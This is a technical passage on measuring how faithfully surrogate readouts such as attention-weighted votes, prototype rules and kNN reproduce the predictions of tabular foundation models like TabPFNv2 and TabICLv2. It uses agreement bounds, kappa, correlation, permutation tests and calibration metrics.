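The KernelICL results are averages over 55 two-class datasets. The original TabICL does slightly better than any fine-tuned version, at 83.05% for a single run and 83.33% for an average over 32.

A head that votes over all the rows loses almost no accuracy, but a vote that a person could check by hand loses more. Miftachov and colleagues measure how widely a vote spreads with its perplexity, $\exp(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight on row $i$. A vote spread evenly over $m$ rows has a perplexity of $m$. For the Gaussian kernel, the perplexity was typically 29% of the number of context rows, so a prediction from a table of 1,000 rows would rest on the equivalent of about 290. Limiting kNN to five neighbours makes the vote easy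 to read but loses 1.6 percentage points against the MLP head. *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, the later ICML version of the paper, describes the benefit as "prediction-layer inspectability" rather than interpretability. The narrower term fits the method better, since everything below the last layer is as opaque as before.

These results show that a transformer can learn activations for which a vote works well, so the hypothesis that an ordinary model does something similar is at least realistic. They don't show that TabICL or TabPFNv2 was already voting before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the network, and two models with similar accuracy can still differ on many predictions.

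Models that vote by construction could also help to calibrate the tests of other models, because we know how their last step works. One could run a single TabPFN-3 estimator without post-processing and apply all the surrogate readouts to it. The vote with the decoder's own weights must agree with the native head on every query, so any disagreement would mean a mistake in the code. The prototype rule does not describe this model's last step, so its agreement with the head shows how well a wrong rule can do on the same tables. If it reached 95%, then 95% agreement between the vote and TabPFNv2 would be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

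## Comparing predicted labels: agreement and the accuracy gap

The most direct test of a surrogate readout is to run it and the native head on the same inputs and compare the classes they predict. The *accuracy gap* is the head's accuracy minus the surrogate's, in percentage points (pp). *Argmax agreement* is the share of inputs on which the two predict the same class. Researchers can get the gap from a benchmark table, but it can be small even when the two often predict different classes, as it was for Craven and Shavlik's decision trees.

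### How the two measures constrain each other

Let $a$ be the head's accuracy, $b$ the surrogate's accuracy and $A$ their agreement. Every test input belongs to one of five groups:

| Group | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| Both right | $r$ |
| Only the head right | $h$ |
| Only the surrogate right | $s$ |
| Both wrong, same label | $e$ |
| Both wrong, different labels | $d$ |

Then $a = r + h$, $b = r + s$ and $A = r + e$. The head and the surrogate disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so

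$$1 - A \;\ge\; h + s \;\ge\; |h - s| = |a - b|$$

They agree whenever both are right, so $A \ge r$. Adding the two accuracies counts the inputs in $r$ twice and those in $h$ and $s$ once. Since $r + h + s$ is at most 1, $a + b \le r + 1$, and therefore $A \ge a + b - 1$. Putting the two results together gives

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

If the head and a surrogate are both 85% accurate, the gap is zero, but their agreement can be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

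The bounds also make raw agreement hard to interpret. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% model's higher agreement is not evidence that it is a better copy, because nobody trained any of the three to copy another.

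The five groups also give a lower bound on $e$, the share of inputs on which the readout rule and the prediction head give the same wrong label. Since $e = A - r$ and $r$ cannot exceed either accuracy, $e \ge A - \min(a, b)$. The bound matters because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an account of a model should cover its mistakes as well as its successes.

### The figures for the three tabular models

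Biloš and colleagues report accuracy and agreement for several surrogates on their 49 datasets. The table adds the range of agreement possible given those accuracies.

| Network | Surrogate | Head's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Possible agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Prototype, final layer | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.718–0.990 | 0.922 |
| TabICLv2 | kNN, final layer | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.720–0.992 | 0.936 |
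| TabICLv2 | Attention-weighted vote | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.334–0.606 | 0.496 |
| TabPFNv2 | Attention-weighted vote, layer 9 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.658–0.950 | 0.874 |
| TabPFNv2 | Prototype, final layer | 0.854 | 0.523 | 0.377–0.669 | 0.518 |
| TabPFNv2 | kNN, final layer | 0.854 | 0.547 | 0.401–0.693 | 0.555 |

TabICLv2's prototype rule is only 1.0 pp less accurate than the head, but the two predict different labels for 7.8% of query rows. Most of this disagreement does not show up in the accuracy gap. The head alone is right on at most 4.4% of rows and the prototype rule alone on at most 3.4%, since these shares differ by 1.0 pp and add up to at most 7.8%. For TabPFNv2's vote, the gap is 5.0 pp and the labels differ on 12.6% of rows.

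These figures are averages over datasets, and averaging can hide further differences. If a surrogate were 4 pp more accurate than the head on half of the datasets and 6 pp less accurate on the other half, the average gap would be 1 pp. Averaging agreement doesn't have this problem, because the disagreement rate on a dataset is never negative and so can't cancel the disagreement on another.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a measure of where the disagreement falls within the range that the two accuracies allow. It subtracts the smallest possible disagreement from the actual disagreement and divides by the width of the range, so 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst. Applied to the averages above, it gives 0.25 for TabICLv2's prototype rule and 0.26 for TabPFNv2's vote. By this measure the two rules match their heads about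 equally well, and the vote's lower agreement mostly reflects its lower accuracy. These scores are rough, because the measure should be computed for each dataset before averaging.

The bound on shared errors is more encouraging for both surrogates. The prototype rule gives the same wrong label as TabICLv2 on at least 6.8% of rows, which is half of TabICLv2's errors. The vote gives the same wrong label as TabPFNv2 on at least 7.0% of rows, or 48% of TabPFNv2's errors. But some shared errors come from the data. If a sick patient's measurements look exactly like those of healthy patients, most good classifiers will make the same mistake, regardless of how they work.

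For Mitra, the audit reports the accuracies of the head (0.860) and the layer-9 vote (0.815), but not how often their labels agree. The bounds allow agreement anywhere from 0.675 to 0.955. In Mitra 1.1, a later release, the vote works best at layer 12, where it agrees with the head on 89% of labels and is 3.4 percentage points less accurate on the 42 OpenML datasets.

Agreement also varies a lot between datasets. On six of the larger ones, Biloš and colleagues measured it with 1,000 context rows and 200 test rows:

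| Dataset | TabPFNv2 and its vote | TabICLv2 and its prototype rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is-this-a-good-customer | 0.996 | 0.963 |
| car | 0.953 | 0.989 |
| red_wine | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| mfeat-fourier | 0.789 | 0.946 |
| mfeat-morphological | 0.753 | 0.869 |
| steel-plates-fault | 0.728 | 0.932 |

The vote's best result, 0.996, is on a dataset where 88% of rows belong to one class. TabPFNv2's accuracy on this dataset didn't change when Biloš and colleagues shuffled the columns eight times, as one would expect if the head always picked the majority class. In that case, any rule that also always picked the majority class would match the head perfectly.

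### Correcting for chance

*Cohen's kappa* is the usual correction for this problem. Let $f_c$ be the share of inputs that the head assigns to class $c$, and $g_c$ the share that the surrogate assigns to it. If the two chose independently but kept these shares, they would agree on a share $A_e = \sum_c f_c\, g_c$ of inputs. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

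It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything worse.

TabPFNv2's vote has an average agreement of 0.874. If there are ten classes and both rules choose them equally often, chance agreement is 0.1, and kappa at this level of agreement is $0.774/0.9 = 0.86$. If there are instead two classes and both rules choose the first on 93% of inputs, chance agreement is $0.93^2 + 0.07^2 = 0.870$, and kappa is only 0.03. Both rules then choose the majority class on 86.7% of inputs and the minority class on 0.7%. The surrogate matches the head on only a tenth of the 7% of inputs that the head assigns to the minority class.

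| Classes, and how often both rules choose them | Chance agreement | Kappa if $A = 0.874$ | Kappa if $A = 0.922$ | Agreement needed for kappa of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, equally often | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Two, equally often | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Two, 68% and 32% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Two, 93% and 7% | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

On the audit's benchmark, always choosing the most common class would be right on 49.9% of rows on average. That average is 68.4% for the 24 two-class datasets, 42.1% for the six three-class datasets and 28.9% for the 19 with more classes. In ten datasets the largest class holds more than 70% of the rows, and in pc1, the most imbalanced, it holds 93%. Biloš and colleagues themselves warn that agreement of 0.85 means much less on these datasets than on a balanced problem with ten classes.

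They require a kappa of at least 0.8 from a faithful surrogate but report only passes and failures, not the values, so it is hard to tell by how much the vote passes. Its average agreement of 0.874 would give a kappa above 0.8 with ten balanced classes, but below 0.8 on a typical two-class dataset.

One problem with kappa is that it can be higher for a surrogate that gets the class frequencies wrong. Suppose that the head chooses class A on 70% of inputs and that two surrogates each agree with it on 80%. The first also chooses A on 70%, with its mistakes split evenly between the classes. Chance agreement is then 0.58 and kappa is 0.52. The second chooses A on only 50%, because all of its mistakes turn an A into a B. This lowers chance agreement to 0.50 and raises kappa to 0.60, even though only the second surrogate is biased toward B.

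Kappa is also unstable when one class is rare. The pc1 dataset has 1,109 rows, so the audit's split leaves about 222 for testing. Suppose the head and the surrogate each assign four test rows to the minority class. If they share two of those rows, kappa is 0.49, and if they share three, it is 0.75. If both always choose the majority class, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so anyone averaging kappa over datasets has to decide how to handle such cases.

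Kappa's most serious limitation for our purposes is that it defines "chance" as guessing at random with the right class frequencies, and any surrogate that someone would propose does better than that. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate on ten balanced classes, with independent errors, will agree on at least 90% of inputs and have a kappa of about 0.89. Kappa corrects for class frequencies, but not for the tendency of accurate classifiers to agree because they are accurate.

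### Accurate students that do not copy their teachers

Researchers studying *knowledge distillation* encountered this problem early. In distillation, one network (the student) is trained to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Stanton and colleagues studied whether the student does reproduce them, mostly using image classifiers. They left the true labels out of the student's training so that it learned only from the teacher.

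In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the teacher was 70.5% accurate, and the student agreed with it on only about 77% of test images. When the teacher was a group of five larger networks, the best student reached 86% agreement.

More accurate students did not always agree more with their teachers. Stanton and colleagues trained teachers on one half of the training images. Students that learned from the teachers' outputs on that same half were more accurate than students that learned from their outputs on the other half, but they agreed less with the teachers.

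A student can copy its teacher closely on an easier task. Stanton and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and deliberately made the teacher weak by training it on only 200 images, which left it 84–86% accurate. A student trained on enough images labelled by this teacher agreed with it on more than 99% of the test set. The bound on shared errors implies that the student gave the same wrong digit as the teacher on at least 13% of images. Agreement that far above the teacher's accuracy is strong evidence of fidelity, because a student could not easily reach it without copying the teacher.

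On CIFAR-100, the main obstacle to agreement was training. The self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student close enough to the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So the student could represent the teacher's function, but training from the usual starting point didn't reach it. A vote or a kNN readout needs no training, so this problem can't explain its disagreements with the network's prediction head.

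Later studies confirmed that students copy their teachers imperfectly, but they disagree on how much this matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found test agreement below 100% in every case. In self-distillation with small datasets, however, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between agreement and performance in language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems, MultiArith and SVAMP. Performance is therefore a poor guide to how well a student copies its teacher, and the same caution applies to a surrogate's accuracy.

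Stanton and colleagues also introduced a control that evaluations of surrogate readouts need. They trained a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. If this agreement is as high as the first student's, the first student agrees with its teacher because both are accurate, not because it copied anything specific to that teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did.

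### Floors and reference points

The simplest control for a surrogate readout is a rule that doesn't use the network. Biloš and colleagues ran kNN on the raw columns of each table. With five neighbours, it agreed with TabPFNv2 on 81.3% of labels and with TabICLv2 on 81.7%. If a surrogate that reads the network's activations doesn't beat these figures, we have learned nothing about the network from it.

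Another network makes a good reference point at the upper end, and TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 can serve as one for each other.

| Agreement with | TabPFNv2's head | TabICLv2's head |
|---|---|---|
| kNN on the raw columns | 0.813 | 0.817 |
| TabPFNv2's vote | 0.874 | 0.862 |
| TabICLv2's prototype rule | not reported | 0.922 |
| TabICLv2's final-layer kNN | not reported | 0.936 |
| The other network's head | 0.934 | 0.934 |

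Both surrogates agree with their models more often than the kNN floor does. The vote reduces the disagreement with TabPFNv2 from 18.7% to 12.6%, and the prototype rule reduces the disagreement with TabICLv2 from 18.3% to 7.8%. However, the floor is rather low, since kNN on raw columns is a weak classifier, with 77.2% accuracy on this benchmark. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, was 82.8% accurate on the same 49 datasets when Biloš and colleagues tuned it, compared with 80.4% for the vote. XGBoost might therefore agree with TabPFNv2 about as often as the vote does, even though it has no access to TabPFNv2. The audit doesn't include this comparison, which would be easy to add.

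TabPFNv2 agrees with TabICLv2, the upper reference point, on 93.4% of labels, but with its own vote on only 87.4%. TabICLv2 therefore predicts TabPFNv2's labels better than a vote based on TabPFNv2's own attention weights. TabICLv2's surrogates reproduce its labels about as well as TabPFNv2 does. Its kNN readout agrees with it on 93.6% of labels, against 93.4% for TabPFNv2, and its prototype rule is slightly below both.

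The table also contains a version of the control that Stanton and colleagues recommend. TabPFNv2's vote agrees with its own head on 87.4% of labels and with TabICLv2's head on 86.2%. Agreement is therefore only 1.2 points higher with the network that supplied the attention weights than with one that did not.

We can work out what this means for the rows where the two networks differ. On rows where their heads give the same label, the vote matches either both or neither, so these rows cannot contribute to the 1.2 points. The whole difference comes from the 6.6% of rows where the heads disagree. Let the vote match TabPFNv2 on a share $x$ of all rows within this group, and TabICLv2 on a share $y$. Then

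$$x - y = 0.012, \qquad x + y \le 0.066$$

and so $x \le 0.039$. The vote matches its own network on at most 59% of the contested rows. Tossing a coin to choose between the two heads' labels would give 50%.

The vote's errors on contested rows do not refute it, because these rows are probably close calls, where the earlier theory predicts that a vote will go wrong even when it supplies most of the head's score. But at least 83.5 of the 87.4 points of the vote's agreement with TabPFNv2 come from rows where a quite different network gives the same answer. Researchers who want to use labels to identify what is specific to a network should therefore report agreement on contested rows separately.

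### From agreement to mechanism

Biloš and colleagues conclude that the two networks reach their predictions in different ways, TabPFNv2 by a vote and TabICLv2 by prototypes.

If the two networks use different mechanisms, they still agree on 93.4% of labels, so the prototype rule's 92.2% agreement with TabICLv2 cannot establish that TabICLv2 uses prototypes. If both networks work in the same way, the vote and the prototype rule cannot both be correct descriptions, although each agrees with its own network on 87% or more of labels. Either way, agreement of around 90% on these datasets is not enough to identify a mechanism.

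Comparing TabICLv2's surrogates leads to the same conclusion. The kNN readout is slightly more accurate than the prototype rule and agrees with the head slightly more often, so agreement alone would favour describing TabICLv2 as looking up neighbours. Biloš and colleagues prefer the prototype rule because it has no parameter to choose and shows the geometry of the activations. These are reasonable reasons to choose a description, but they are not evidence about which computation the network performs.

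Low agreement is much more informative. A prototype rule on TabPFNv2's final layer agrees with the head on 51.8% of labels, far below the floor of 81.3%, so we can reject the rule as an account of TabPFNv2's predictions. Biloš and colleagues also found that prototype rules on TabPFNv2's and TabICLv2's activations agreed with each other on 54.2% of labels. They take this as a sign that the networks behave alike in their predictions but not in their internal representations. That may well be true, but one rule is 52.3% accurate and the other 85.4%, so they could not have agreed on more than 66.9% of labels whatever the representations looked like.

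### Nearest neighbours in image networks

Researchers drew conclusions about mechanism from kNN agreement well before anyone applied it to tabular data. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, trained three image networks of increasing depth on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes. They ran kNN with $k = 30$ on the activations just before the final layer and measured how often it gave the same label as the network. Agreement rose during training and came close to 100% for the deepest network. They proposed that a deep network learns a new space for its inputs and then, in effect, predicts by nearest-neighbour search in that space.

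They also ran two linear classifiers on the same activations, logistic regression and a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes). Both also matched the networks very closely, without looking up any neighbours, so near-perfect agreement is not evidence for kNN over linear rules. If anything, it should be evidence for the linear rules, because each network's last layer was linear.

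One of Cohen and colleagues' experiments did separate the candidates. Once a network trained on random labels had memorised the training set, its output probabilities on test images moved away from those of kNN, and less consistently from those of the linear classifiers. They interpret this as a sign that networks resemble kNN when they generalise well. It seems at least as natural to conclude that the linear rules describe the head under both conditions, while kNN describes it only when the classes form tight, well-separated clusters, as in neural collapse.

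Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, repeated the comparison with a single neighbour on 1,000 test images per dataset. At the last layer, the neighbour's label matched the network's prediction on 99.8% of MNIST images and 88.1% of CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that kNN is a global approximation of the network when this share approaches 1. The MNIST figure is less impressive than it looks, because activations from the first layer already gave 96.2% agreement, which left little room for improvement.

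Yadav and Chaudhuri then tested whether the network's predictions depended on these neighbours. For each of 500 test images, they removed its $k$ nearest neighbours from the training set, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the prediction changed. It changed for at most about 1% of MNIST images and for 19–23% of CIFAR-10 images. Removing 20 neighbours changed no more predictions than removing one. This suggests that many of the changes came from retraining itself, but they did not report a control that retrained on the full training set.

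Rajani and colleagues included a better control in a similar test on BERT, a language model. When they removed the 10% of training examples that kNN retrieved most often, performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. So the retrieved examples did matter for training, but they could have shaped the network's weights without the finished network looking them up to make a prediction.

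### Nearest neighbours in networks for tables

kNN on the final layer agrees with the prediction head much more often for TabICLv2 than for TabPFNv2. For TabICLv2, the two agree on 93.3% of labels with one neighbour and 94.1% with ten, and Euclidean and cosine distance give nearly the same results. For TabPFNv2, agreement is 52.8% with one neighbour and 57.2% with ten, well below that of kNN on the raw columns. Mitra falls in between, with 83% agreement at layer 9.

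Agreement also depends on the choice of distance. Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the activations according to how they vary together, lowers TabICLv2's agreement to between 67% and 73%. Biloš and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the rescaling from few context rows. Low agreement is therefore evidence against the specific rule and distance tested, not against all similarity-based rules.

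The audit also contains conflicting figures for TabPFNv2. One appendix table gives the agreement between TabPFNv2 and Euclidean kNN at layer 9 as 0.54 with one neighbour and 0.56 with five, while another gives 0.77 for both. The tables come from runs with different numbers of random seeds (ten and five), but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 percentage points.

The higher figure seems more likely to be correct. The first table's layer 9 values are nearly the same as the layer 11 values in both tables, so its layer 9 row may come from the final layer. Linear probes also do much better at layer 9 (0.78 accuracy) than at layer 11 (0.60), and kNN would probably show a similar difference. Biloš and colleagues would need to check their code to settle the question.

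Their main conclusion, that plain kNN on layer 9 does not account well for TabPFNv2's predictions, holds either way, because both figures are below the floor of about 0.81. But if the higher figure is right, the vote's agreement of 0.874 is only 10 points above kNN at the same layer, instead of more than 30.

Biloš and colleagues narrowed the difference further with a softer, distance-weighted form of kNN at layer 9, using a fitted temperature. It agreed with TabPFNv2 on 83.7% of labels, which is above the floor and about 3.7 points below the attention-weighted vote. This form of kNN is also a weighted vote, so that gap is the only evidence from labels alone that TabPFNv2 weights votes by attention rather than by some other measure of similarity.

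## Comparing probabilities: correlation and calibration

Comparing labels treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same prediction, although a doctor would act on them differently. A stricter test compares the probabilities themselves. The audit mainly uses Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, which is familiar but misses some of the differences that matter most here.

### Pearson's r and two ways it fails

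Let $p_{jc}$ be the probability that the native head gives class $c$ on test row $j$, and $q_{jc}$ the surrogate's probability for the same class and row. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j,c} (p_{jc} - \bar{p})(q_{jc} - \bar{q})}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,c} (p_{jc} - \bar{p})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j,c} (q_{jc} - \bar{q})^2}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the averages of all the entries. The result is 1 whenever the points $(q_{jc}, p_{jc})$ lie exactly on a rising straight line. It doesn't matter how steep the line is.

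Suppose there are two classes and four test rows. The native head gives class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, and the surrogate gives it 0.545, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.455. Each surrogate probability is a tenth as far from 0.5 as the head's, so the correlation is $r = 1$, and the two also predict the same label for all four rows. But the surrogate is much less confident than the head, with every probability within 0.05 of 0.5.

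The correlation can also be high when the labels often disagree. Suppose that on six rows the head gives class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.52, 0.10 and 0.05, and the surrogate gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.45, 0.48, 0.10 and 0.05. Then $r = 0.99$, but only four of the six labels agree. The four confident rows account for 99.8% of the variation in the head's probabilities, so the two rows where the labels differ hardly affect $r$.

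### How pooling changes the result

The formula above pools all rows and classes into one list. With $C$ classes, both averages are $1/C$, because the probabilities in each row add up to 1. A surrogate therefore gets a higher correlation for assigning more probability to the common class, even if it reproduces nothing else about the head's predictions.

Suppose that the head and a surrogate both give the majority class a probability of 0.88 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that their ups and downs from row to row are unrelated. If we correlate the majority-class probabilities alone, $r$ is 0. If we pool both classes, the average distance from 0.5 dominates, and

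$$r = \frac{0.38^2}{0.38^2 + 0.08^2} = 0.96$$

Another option is to correlate the two sets of probabilities within each row and average over rows. With two classes, this adds nothing to the argmax agreement $A$. Each set's deviations from 0.5 are equal and opposite, so $r$ for a row is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't, and the average is $2A - 1$.

Biloš and colleagues define $r$ as the correlation between the rule's and the model's predicted probabilities on the test rows. They compute it separately for each dataset and then average over datasets, so that large datasets don't dominate. This definition doesn't specify how to combine the classes, which could greatly affect $r$ on imbalanced data.

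### The vote's correlation with TabPFNv2

On the 49 datasets, with 20 random seeds each, the layer-9 vote correlates with TabPFNv2's probabilities at an average $r$ of 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across datasets.

The correlation falls as the number of classes grows, averaging 0.93 with two classes, 0.88 with three to eight, and 0.80 with ten. A straight-line fit gives a drop of 0.016 per class. Biloš and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how well a vote can represent many classes, rather than to a change in TabPFNv2's mechanism. But the trend is fairly loose. The rank correlation between $r$ and the number of classes is −0.60, and MIC and MiceProtein, which both have eight classes, have correlations of 0.974 and 0.799.

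They name three ten-class sets of handwritten digits as the worst cases: mfeat-zernike (0.71), mfeat-factors (0.71) and semeion (0.76). But their table includes a much lower value, 0.495, for analcatdata_dmft, which has only six classes.

One possible reason for such a low value is that the head itself is unsure. If the surrogate's errors are unrelated to the head's probabilities and have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the head's probabilities have standard deviation $s$, then

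$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma/s)^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 0.97 when $s = 0.4$ but 0.51 when $s = 0.06$, although the surrogate is equally far from the head in both cases. A low $r$ on a dataset that nobody can predict well may therefore reflect the dataset more than the rule.

The correlations for single attention heads show the effect of ignoring scale. On the diabetes dataset, the full vote has an $r$ of 0.983, but the six heads' individual votes have $r$ values from −0.400 to 0.977, with a mean of 0.642. Presumably the poorly correlated heads vary little from row to row and so hardly move the combined vote, although $r$ makes them look as important as the others. Biloš and colleagues describe the six heads as lying within 0.05 to 0.10 of their mean, which doesn't fit these figures.

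### The permutation null

How high would $r$ be if the vote had nothing to do with the prediction? To find out, Biloš and colleagues shuffled the rows 1,000 times and recomputed $r$ each time. They report

$$z = \frac{r - \text{mean of shuffled } r}{\text{standard deviation of shuffled } r}$$

The average $z$ is about 6.8, so the vote usually does far better than its shuffled versions. But $z$ and $r$ rank the datasets very differently:

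| Dataset | Classes | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 2 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 6.95 |
| Is-this-a-good-customer | 2 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 1.46 |
| MIC | 8 | 0.974 | 0.727 | 8.95 |
| car | 4 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 13.51 |
| MiceProtein | 8 | 0.799 | 0.665 | 11.58 |
| analcatdata_dmft | 6 | 0.495 | 0.451 | 1.99 |

The strangest row is Is-this-a-good-customer, where $r$ is nearly perfect but only 1.46 standard deviations above the shuffled average. Class imbalance is probably part of the explanation. OpenML's *Is-this-a-good-customer* (2022) presents the data as an exercise in handling imbalanced classes. Shuffling the context labels leaves 88% of them as "good customer", so the vote still gives that class about 0.88 on average. As in the pooling example, this alone can produce a very high $r$. For example, if the shuffled correlations averaged 0.947 with a standard deviation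 of 0.020, an $r$ of 0.976 would give a $z$ of 1.45.

Class imbalance can't fully explain a high $r$ with a low $z$, because the audit also found this pattern in a version of TabPFNv2 that predicts numbers and so has no classes. On Moneyball, a table of baseball statistics, $r$ is 0.945 but $z$ is only 2.00, so the shuffled correlations must vary widely.

A vote computed from shuffled targets can still correlate strongly with the real predictions, because all the query rows draw on the same context rows. Suppose the query rows differ mainly in whether they attend more to one group of context rows or to another. After shuffling, the two groups will have slightly different average targets by chance. The shuffled vote then rises or falls steadily as attention shifts from one group to the other, so the correlation may be strongly positive or strongly negative.

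This explanation assumes that the audit shuffled the context rows' labels. "Row permutation" could also mean shuffling the query rows, but $z$ would then be roughly $r\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ query rows, or about 15 on Moneyball.

A $z$ of 1.46 also shouldn't be converted to a p-value using a normal distribution. Correlations can't exceed 1, so their shuffled distribution can be far from normal. On Moneyball, $z$ was 2.00, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.02 under a normal distribution, but the shuffles gave 0.0006. Reporting the share of shuffles that reach the observed $r$ would be better.

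Even a very high $z$ shows only that the vote does better with the right labels than with scrambled ones, which would be true of almost any sensible classifier. To learn whether the vote captures something particular to TabPFNv2, we would need the same reference points as for labels, namely kNN on the raw columns and TabICLv2.

### Calibration error and log loss

Calibration concerns whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the test rows into bins by the probability of the predicted class and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

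$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of rows in bin $b$. Biloš and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. They also report the *log loss*, the average of $-\ln q_{jy}$, where $q_{jy}$ is the probability given to the true class $y$ of row $j$. Confident mistakes increase the log loss sharply.

| Network | Prediction rule | ECE | Log loss |
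|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Native head | 0.043 | 0.329 |
| TabPFNv2 | Attention-weighted vote, layer 9 | 0.201 | 0.625 |
| TabICLv2 | Native head | 0.042 | 0.303 |
| TabICLv2 | Prototype, final layer | 0.463 | 1.058 |
| TabICLv2 | kNN, final layer | 0.115 | 2.840 |
| TabICLv2 | Attention-weighted vote | 0.125 | 1.094 |

Both proposed surrogates are much worse calibrated than the networks they approximate. The vote's calibration error is almost five times TabPFNv2's, and the prototype rule's is eleven times TabICLv2's. These differences are far larger than the uncertainty from the choice of datasets (the 95% interval for the prototype rule runs from 0.404 to 0.522). The prototype rule is also poorly calibrated on older releases of TabICL, with errors of 0.416 and 0.433.

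The log loss of 1.058 is very bad for a rule that is 85.4% accurate. Given the numbers of classes in the 49 datasets, a rule that gave every class the same probability would score about 1.2.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but for the prototype rule we can bound how much each contributes. Overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate, 0.146, because confidence can't exceed 1. Underconfidence must account for the rest, which is at least 0.317. It probably comes from the softmax that converts the rule's distances into probabilities. If a query row is 1.0 from one class mean and 1.5 from another, the nearer class gets a probability of only 0.62. If the activations were all ten times larger, the distances would be 10 and 15, and the nearer class would get 0.993. So the probabilities depend on the scale of the activations, which is not part of the idea that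 TabICLv2 predicts by prototypes.

kNN has the opposite problem. With five neighbours, a class that none of them belongs to gets a probability of zero. If that class is the true one, the log loss is infinite unless the software puts a floor under the probabilities. With a floor of $10^{-15}$, every such row adds 34.5 to the sum, and 8% of them would be enough to explain almost all of the 2.840. The figure then reflects the floor as much as the rule.

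Both measures compare the surrogate with the true labels rather than with the native head, so they can favour a surrogate whose predictions bear little relation to the network's. On TabICLv2, the attention-weighted vote does about as well as always guessing the most common class, yet its ECE is much lower than the prototype rule's. A rule that ignored its input and always returned the class frequencies would have an ECE near zero.

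### What a fitted temperature could repair

The usual remedy for bad calibration is temperature scaling, which Prior Labs also offers for TabPFN-3. With a temperature of $T$, the prototype rule gives

$$q(c) \propto \exp\!\big(-\mathrm{dist}(z, \mu_c)/T\big)$$

One can raise each class's share of the vote to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to add up to 1. A $T$ below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. Neither version changes the winning class, so accuracy and agreement stay the same.

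In the first worked example, a temperature of $1/15$ turns 0.545, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.455 into 0.937, 0.917, 0.083 and 0.063. These are close to the head's 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05. Temperature scaling cannot fix the second example, because no temperature can move a probability from 0.45 to 0.55.

Biloš and colleagues fit a temperature for their soft version of kNN but not for the vote or the prototype rule, so we can only estimate how much it would help those two. It should help the prototype rule a lot, because at least two thirds of that rule's calibration error is underconfidence, which a lower temperature reduces. For the vote, the rank correlations give some indication. With two classes, changing the temperature never changes the order in which the surrogate ranks the rows, so no temperature can remove a mismatch in that order. On diabetes the rank correlation is 0.991, which leaves little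 that rescaling couldn't fix. The average over all 49 datasets is 0.85, so some of the mismatch would probably remain on other datasets.

A temperature would not help kNN much, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Fitting the temperature $T$ to the true labels improves calibration, while fitting it to the head's probabilities improves fidelity. The results should be similar here because the heads are well calibrated, but a faithful surrogate for a badly calibrated network should be badly calibrated too. The fit also needs separate rows, because each context row helped determine its own class mean in the prototype rule, and in TabICLv2 the context rows' activations already contain their labels. It would be safer to hide the labels of some rows, run those rows as queries, and fit $T$ on them.

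### KL divergence, rank correlation and per-class correlation

*KL divergence* compares the two sets of probabilities directly. For one row it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the head and the surrogate give identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when the surrogate gives almost no probability to a class to which the head gives substantial probability. With kNN it is often infinite.

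*Spearman's* $\rho$ replaces every probability with its rank and then computes Pearson's $r$ on the ranks. *Kendall's* $\tau$ looks at pairs of rows, subtracts the number that the two rules put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, and divides by the total. Here are all the measures on the two worked examples:

| Measure | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.99 |
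| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.94 |
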